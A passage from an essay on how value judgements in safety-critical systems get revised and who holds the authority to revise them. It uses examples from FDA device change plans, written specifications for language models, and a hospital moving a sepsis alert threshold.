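The FDA also recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users that the device has a plan, what has been changed and how the device now performs. Public summaries should describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but can leave out trade secrets. A patients' group could use such a summary to find the margin and object to it. The FDA's examples are invented, so they can't show whether authorised plans have led to safer devices or how often people read the summaries.

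### Written specifications for language models

Companies that make general-purpose language models often express their value judgements in prose. Anthropic's public constitution describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. Anthropic can edit its constitution in minutes, but the edit changes an existing model only through further training. In that training, the company uses the text to help produce or grade example answers, then adjusts the model to give more answers like the good ones.

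Suppose a company adds a sentence telling its model to recommend emergency care when a delay could be fatal, even if an emergency is unlikely. "Unlikely" could mean 10% or 1%, and the training examples will largely determine which one the model learns. Testers can use the method from the triage study to infer the model's threshold before and after training. If it falls from 9% to 5%, the implied ratio rises from about 10 to 19. Testers should also check unrelated behaviour. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a change to a different part of the software, and training can affect a language model just as unexpectedly.

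A company or hospital can also put a ratio directly into the instructions for one product. This takes effect immediately and states the judgement more precisely than prose does. But not every model in the triage study followed its ratio closely, so either method requires behavioural testing.

### A hospital moves an alert threshold

Suppose the hospital in the first section's example has been using Setting B of its detector and now lowers the threshold to get Setting A. If the 10,000 patients are one year's admissions, the detector will find 40 more ill patients a year and raise 1,470 more false alarms. Several groups need to know about this change.

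| Who must know | What changes |
|---|---|
| Ward nurses and doctors | About one alert in 12 is correct, down from two in nine |
| Emergency team | About six alerts a day instead of two |
| Managers | About 500 more staff hours a year, if each alert takes 20 minutes |
| Manufacturer | The hospital is using a different setting, which may be outside the range the manufacturer tested |
| Patients' representatives | Fewer missed illnesses, but more unnecessary checks and perhaps longer waits for other patients |

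Before the change, the hospital should run the new threshold on recent records and calculate the errors for different groups of patients as well as overall. It should also check that alerts reach the right people. Afterwards, it has to measure how quickly staff respond, to detect alarm fatigue. It will take time to learn whether the detector catches 90% of ill patients, because only about 50 will be admitted in the first three months. If the detector catches 45 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Successful alerts are also hard to count, because an alert may look like a false alarm if a nurse treats the patient early enough to prevent a crisis.

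The hospital should decide in advance what would make it return to the old setting. The FDA includes this among the questions for manufacturers to consider when they plan an update.

A log should show the old and new thresholds, the date, who entered the change and who approved it. A separate note should give the test results and the reason for the change, including the judgement that a missed illness is at least 36.75 times as bad as a false alarm. Clinicians also need an updated summary. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* describes a one-page "Model Facts" label designed for software that predicts sepsis. It lists the version, the place of use, directions and warnings. A log of risk scores and alerts would let a reviewer confirm that the software uses the new threshold. A promise of openness has little effect without such records. *Values and Principles*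 points out that a hospital can publish a principle of transparency and still keep no record that connects an AI product's output to clinical decisions.

Nurses could contest the change through the hospital's safety committee if the extra alerts keep them from other patients. A patients' council could ask why the hospital chose this ratio, and the manufacturer could object if the setting is outside the tested range. A patient whose care was delayed could complain or sue, but would need evidence from the logs that the threshold contributed to the delay.

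### The case against easy revision

If each hospital sets its own threshold, two patients with the same 5% risk may get different care because they live in different towns. That is hard to defend when the hospitals have similar staff and equipment. But a single cutoff on a raw score doesn't guarantee equal treatment if base rates differ between hospitals. A national body could set the ratio, or a permitted range, and let hospitals adjust the cutoff to their own patients. Hospitals that wanted a different ratio would have to publish their reasons.

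Adjustable settings also invite commercial pressure. A hospital that charges for each test earns more with a low threshold, while an insurer saves money with a high one. Healthcare Innovation reports that Elevance Health, an American insurer, uses AI to automate part of its approval of treatments but keeps human review for denials. This adds a check on wrongful denials, which save the insurer money and hurt the patient, although the account comes from an Elevance executive. Fixing the threshold would not remove this pressure, because the manufacturer that sets it also has customers to please. A useful safeguard is to require outside approval for any change that benefits the organisation making it but disadvantages patients.

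The most serious objection to revising value judgements in life-critical systems is that a change can invalidate earlier safety tests. Engineers can compute a new collision-avoidance table quickly, but they then have to repeat the simulations and flight tests. One solution is to test a range of settings in advance and block any setting outside it. Frequent changes also make each setting harder to evaluate. A hospital that moved its threshold every month would see only about 17 ill patients at each setting, too few to tell a good setting from a mediocre one. It could instead review the threshold once a year, except when there is an urgent fault.

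These precautions can also do harm, since people can die while an outdated setting remains in use. After MADIT-RIT, every delay in reprogramming older defibrillators left patients exposed to treatment they might not need. The right amount of caution depends on the device. A hospital can reasonably experiment more freely with alerts, which staff can ignore, than a manufacturer can with implanted defibrillators.

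### Ability and authority

A technician with the right password can change an alert threshold, but the password doesn't give the technician the authority to decide that a missed illness is 37 times as bad as a false alarm rather than 20 times. Conversely, a hospital's clinical committee may have the authority to choose a threshold but be unable to change it because the hospital bought a product with a fixed one. Software can address both problems by letting staff change the threshold, but only after the committee has approved the new value.

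The authority to make a value judgement should depend on who bears the harm. A patient has a strong claim to decide how to weigh a needless operation on her own body, but not how many nursing hours other patients should lose to false alarms. Pedestrians can't individually consent to every automated car they meet, so Porter and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy regulator could consent for them.

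Chatbot companies often have both the ability and, in practice, the authority to change the criteria for acting on what their systems detect, as OpenAI did when it loosened its criteria for reporting threats to the police. People without the expertise to set a threshold could still have some authority over it. For example, a patients' council could be able to make a hospital reconsider a threshold and publish its reasons, while the clinical committee still made the final decision.
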